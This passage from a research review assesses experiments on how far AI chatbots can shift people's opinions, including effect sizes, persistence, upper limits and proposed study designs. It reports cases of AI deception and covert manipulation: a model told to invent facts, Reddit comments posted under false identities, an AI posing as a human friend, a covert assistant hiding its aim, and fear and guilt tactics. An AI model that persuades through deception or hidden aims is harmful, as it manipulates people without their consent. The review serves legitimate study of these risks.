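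| Chatbots, 2025 British experiments | 42,357 British adults | 9 minutes | 9.4 pp, or 15.9 pp in the most persuasive conversations | One model had orders to invent facts | Instructions, training, choice of replies | 36 to 42% after a month |
| Chatbots, 2026 contests | British adults | 14 minutes | 13.9 pp in the first two experiments | Not tested | Instructions to supply facts | About 15% after 5 to 10 months |
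| Coached debaters, 2026 contests | British adults | Similar | 9.7 pp | Not tested | Research, practice, coaching | No detectable effect for human persuaders |
| GPT-4o arguing for conspiracy theories | Americans unsure about a theory | One conversation | Belief up 13.6 points | Yes | Removal of safeguards | Not measured before a correction |
| Chatbots promoting petitions | 14,779 British adults | 7 minutes | 12.8 to 19.7 pp more signatures | Not tested | Instructions | Not measured |
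| Covert AI comments on Reddit | Authors of 1,061 posts | Written comments | 17 to 18% said their view had changed | Yes, including false identities | Best of 16 replies | Not measured |
| AI posing as a human friend | 22 volunteers | One week | 46% installed an app | Yes, about being human | Gaining trust | Not measured |
| Covert assistant | 1,422 American voters | Eight weeks | About 1 point | It hid its aim | Frequent, natural mentions | Not measured |
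| Open argument in the same study | 632 American voters | One conversation | About 12 points | Not tested | Instructions | Not measured |

The experiments on policy opinions agree more closely than their different units make it seem. One attentive conversation with a chatbot moved people by roughly 9 to 14 points, in two countries and with many models. Advertisements and passing mentions moved them by about 1 point. This gap is much larger than the 4-point gap between the AI and the coached debaters.

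The evidence on persistence is also consistent with effects that fade steadily over months, though the studies cover different subjects. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had the assistant praise social media to some participants and give others a balanced account. About 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. In the British experiments, around 40 percent remained after a month and 15 percent after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that an effect on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks.

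Permission to lie made less difference than we might expect. The conspiracy experiments, in which the model could invent evidence, produced shifts of about the same size as the policy experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested dishonest tactics more directly with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model to use tactics such as stirring up fear or guilt raised the share of its replies containing them from 8.8 to 30.3 percent in conversations about public policy. But people's beliefs and actions changed no more often than when the model had only a hidden goal.

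The other outcomes in the table are harder to compare because a signature, an installed app and a shift on a slider have no common unit, and the persuaders had different goals.

### Why a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit

An experiment that finds a real effect sets a lower bound:

upper limit ≥ largest effect any persuader has achieved under the same conditions

If chatbots moved British participants by 15.9 percentage points, the upper limit on persuasion for similar people in similar conversations is at least about 16 points. A later experiment can raise this bound, but can lower it only by revealing a mistake in the earlier one. A failure to persuade is much weaker evidence about the limit, because another method might have worked.

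Researchers often look for a limit by increasing something and seeing whether persuasion stops growing. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the covert assistant. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, yet the assistant persuaded them no better. A single open conversation moved people from the same group of voters ten times as far, so the flat result showed a limit on what brief mentions can do, rather than on how far opinions on basic income can move.

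Similarly, in the 2025 British experiments, more computing had no clear effect on persuasion among models post-trained by their developers. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points.

Testing a persuader with only one set of instructions can also make it look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues found GPT-5 nearly twice as persuasive with plain instructions as with the fact-based ones that had worked best in Britain. A levelling-off in one outcome is also a poor guide to another, since fact-based instructions changed opinions well but were the worst for collecting petition signatures.

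For good evidence of an upper limit, many different methods of persuasion would have to level off at about the same effect, on a scale where people could still have moved further. Ideally, researchers could also test the reason for the limit separately. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but their experiments did not reach an obvious one.

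### How many claims a larger effect would take

Reading time is one possible limit, because the chatbots seem to persuade largely through the number of claims they make. The 2026 contests allow a rough calculation, which Hackenburg and colleagues do not make themselves. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and moved people by 9.7 pp, while the unrestricted AI made about 37 and moved them by 13.9 pp.

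Across the groups in the first two experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling added about the same amount. From 12 to 37 claims is 1.62 doublings, so each doubling added 4.2 ÷ 1.62, or about 2.6 pp:

effect = 9.7 + 2.6 × log₂(claims ÷ 12)

To reach 20 pp, the AI would need another 6.1 pp, which would take 2.36 more doublings of the number of claims, to about 190. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or 52 per claim. At that rate, 190 claims would fill almost 10,000 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the time to answer.

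If this curve is right, reading time limits persuasion in a single sitting quite severely, because few people outside a paid study would read political argument for 40 minutes. It limits an assistant that people use regularly much less, since they could read that much over a week or two. But they might have forgotten some of the early claims by then, and nobody knows whether claims spread over many days add up the same way.

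The 40-minute figure is also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the difference between the two versions of the AI is 2.8 to 5.5 pp. Reaching 20 pp would take about 430 claims and roughly 90 minutes of reading at the low end, and about 130 claims and roughly 30 minutes at the high end. Reading time depends on writing style too. The slowed AI used only about 29 words per claim, and at that rate 190 claims would take 23 minutes.

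A bigger problem is that very different curves pass through the same two points. One of them, 17.5 × claims ÷ (claims + 9.7), levels off just below 17.5 percentage points.

| Curve through both points | Effect at 74 claims | Claims needed for 20 pp |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20.1 pp | 73 |
| Logarithmic | 16.5 pp | 190 |
| Levels off at 17.5 pp | 15.5 pp | No number is enough |

Results from the other groups in the contests favour a curved line over a straight one, but they don't show what happens far beyond 37 claims. An experiment with twice as many claims could probably rule out the straight line. It would still be hard to distinguish the logarithmic curve from the levelling one, because they differ by only 1 pp at that point. That would take many more claims, perhaps 150, where the logarithmic curve predicts about 19 pp and the levelling one about 16.5 pp.

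Even a perfectly known curve would describe only one strategy. The most persuasive conversations of 2025 had 22.5 claims and an effect of 15.9 percentage points, whereas the logarithmic curve predicts 12.1 points for that many claims. Some of this difference probably comes from the topics or the participants, since the average conversation of 2025 also had an effect about 2.5 points larger than the curve predicts. The rest may come from the combination of model, training and instructions. Some of the effect that the curve attributes to claims may also come from the fast AI's shorter delays and fuller arguments. People who receive claims faster than they can weigh them may stop taking them in.

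### Reasons the estimates may be too low

Researchers cannot threaten people, exploit a bereavement or talk someone into serious harm, as a ruthless persuader would. Linch argues that such restrictions hide part of what AI can do. He compares two tests of GPT-4o against human users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview. It ranked around the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid people to rate its arguments, and around the 98th in the covert experiment on the forum itself.

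The comparison is suggestive, but one test measured paid raters' opinions of an argument, while the other measured marks given by people who had asked for counterarguments. Selection and invented identities also gave the forum comments an advantage.

Most experiments also used only written instructions to steer a model. Velez and colleagues told their assistant to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. The 2025 reward model only chose among ready-made replies, whereas a determined developer could train a model over many rounds on people's responses.

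Nearly all the persuaders were strangers who met the listener once, whereas an assistant might earn people's trust over months of good advice. The covert assistant had only four weeks to do this before it began to argue, and people's trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The models tested are also older than the current ones by the time the results appear. The contests against expert humans ended in May 2026 and still included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Velez and colleagues could already use Claude Sonnet 5 for their study that summer. In a separate trial with 1,000 paid participants, one conversation with it moved opinions on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2.

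### Reasons they may be too high

That trial also suggests that paid survey participants are easier to persuade than other people. The open conversation in the main study, with registered voters recruited by email, moved opinions on the same subject by only 0.36 standard deviations. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the difference in participants may not explain the whole gap. Even these voters were unusually willing to take part, since only 4,423 of the 4.97 million people invited enrolled, or fewer than one in a thousand.

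Other features of the experiments helped the persuaders. Participants heard only the chatbot's side, and most had nothing to lose by agreeing. In ordinary life, most people refuse to talk to a persuader.

Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In most of the experiments, they rated the same statement shortly before and after a conversation that was plainly meant to change the rating. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness would not last for months, and the AI's effect was still detectable after five to ten months. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 pp was real persuasion, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 pp that disappeared was persuasion that faded and how much was never persuasion. This is less of a concern in the petition experiments, because people signed with their own names and agreed to receive emails.

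These problems bear on the upper limit in different ways. Answers given to please the researchers inflate the lower bound itself. Paying participants to read the message doesn't inflate the bound for attentive people, but the result is misleading when applied to voters who will never read the message. Similarly, experiments without a rival persuader may measure one-sided persuasion correctly and still greatly overstate what either side would achieve in an election.

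### The people an average hides

The average effect can be small even if a few people are far more susceptible than the rest. Researchers cannot identify those people directly, because they can observe what each person thinks either with or without talking to the persuader, but not both.

We might expect such people to show up in the spread of answers. Suppose opinions in the control group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a persuader moves 2 percent of people by 50 points and everyone else not at all. The average rises by 1 point. The standard deviation becomes

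√(25² + 0.02 × 0.98 × 50²) ≈ 26

An experiment with 2,000 people in each group could easily miss a change from 25 to 26. Yet across a million users, 20,000 would have changed their minds dramatically. The covert assistant's average effect of about 1 point is compatible with such large changes in a small share of people, although nothing in the data suggests them.

Comparing subgroups can identify susceptible people only if they have something in common that the researchers recorded. The 2026 contests covered 49 subgroups by age, politics, personality and so on, but someone might be susceptible because of a recent divorce or a worry about money. Many participants discussed several issues on different days. If the same people changed their views a lot every time, that would be better evidence of susceptibility than any demographic comparison.

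Participants' written replies can also show differences that their ratings hide. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories. The participants most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others may have deferred to the same replies because they imagined that the chatbot drew on all available knowledge. Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people beforehand what they think a chatbot is and how it works, because an average result combines these opposite reactions. Their examples come from people who resisted, so they are better evidence of who is hard to persuade than of who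 is easy to persuade.

### When the scale runs out

A scale from 0 to 100 can also create an apparent limit on persuasion, because people who already agree have little room to move. Suppose half of an audience starts at 40 and the other half at 85, and different persuaders could move everyone up by 30, 60 or 90 points if the scale allowed it.

| Strength of the push | Gain from 40 | Gain from 85 | Average gain |
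|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 60 points | 60 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 90 points | 60 | 15 | 37.5 |

The third persuader is 50% stronger than the second, but their averages are identical. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that persuasion had reached its limit.

The 2026 contests show some sign that a lack of room on the scale limits measured effects. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues think a lack of room may explain part of the difference. In one of the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose policies with moderate initial support to reduce this problem. Average effects of 10 to 16 points are well short of what the scale allows, so a lack of room can't be the main reason that effects are no larger. It will matter more as persuaders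 improve, and it already makes comparisons among supporters unreliable. Researchers could test more people who start out opposed, or use outcomes with more room, such as hours volunteered.

### Experiments that would tell more

An experiment with repeated sessions could show whether persuasion builds up, levels off or provokes resistance. The main practical difficulty is that participants drop out. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, asked Italian adults to discuss one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four and 770 provided usable data. Those who stay are probably the ones who enjoy talking with the model, so an effect may seem to grow partly because the others have left. The researchers also did not instruct the models to persuade, and every participant talked with one. Their data can show how conversations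 develop, but a test of persuasion would need a comparison group that met on the same schedule and talked about something else.

Such an experiment should also keep measuring the effect after the persuasion stops. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, we do not know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

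The ethical difficulty is getting consent without revealing the persuasion. If researchers warn participants that an assistant will try to change their views over several months, the participants will be on guard, and the study will no longer measure covert persuasion. If researchers give no warning, participants have not agreed to what is happening to them. A successful experiment would also leave participants with opinions that the researchers gave them. Researchers can correct false claims at the end, but participants who drop out may never see the correction.

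Repeating one protocol with each generation of models would show whether persuasion is still improving. Chen and colleagues came close to this with two rounds in August and November 2025, and their results show why every round should include an old model. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 changed the minds of 12.7 percent of people in the first round and 10.7 percent in the second. The second round had different participants, and the models argued against whatever each of them believed. OpenAI's newer model beat its older one by 2.8 percentage points across the two rounds, but by 4.8 points if we compare each with Grok in the same round. Each estimate has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, so a convincing trend would need larger samples and more rounds.

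The ethical problem with this research is that it produces the data a developer would need to train a better persuader. Every round records thousands of conversations and how far each one changed someone's mind. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 contests, partly for this reason and partly because people reveal personal details in them. The restriction is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for susceptible individuals, who don't show up in averages.

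Experiments with higher stakes would show whether people become more careful when a mistake could harm them. Akbulut and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real for 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants could invest a small bonus according to a plan they had discussed with the model, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious because the researchers consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Compared with written information cards, the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health test, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the way people invest one pound is weak evidence of what they would do with their savings, and even weaker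 evidence of what medical decisions they would make.

Researchers could raise the stakes more safely by having AI try to persuade people to do things that are good for them, such as giving up smoking. An ethics committee might well approve such a study. It would show how far AI can move people on decisions that matter, but people may be much harder to talk into decisions that hurt them.

Finally, researchers could have opposing persuaders compete for the same listener, randomly assigning people to hear one side, the other, both or neither. If a strong model alone moves people by 14 points and a weaker rival alone moves them 8 points the other way, addition predicts a net shift of 6 points when people hear both. A larger shift would mean that the stronger model can overcome its opponent's arguments, and a smaller one would mean that hearing objections makes people harder to move. Researchers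 should also vary the order, since people may favour whoever spoke last.

When a question has a known answer, this design requires someone to argue for a false one as skilfully as possible, and some participants would hear only that side. Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions about values, but they then cannot tell whether competition helps people reach the truth.
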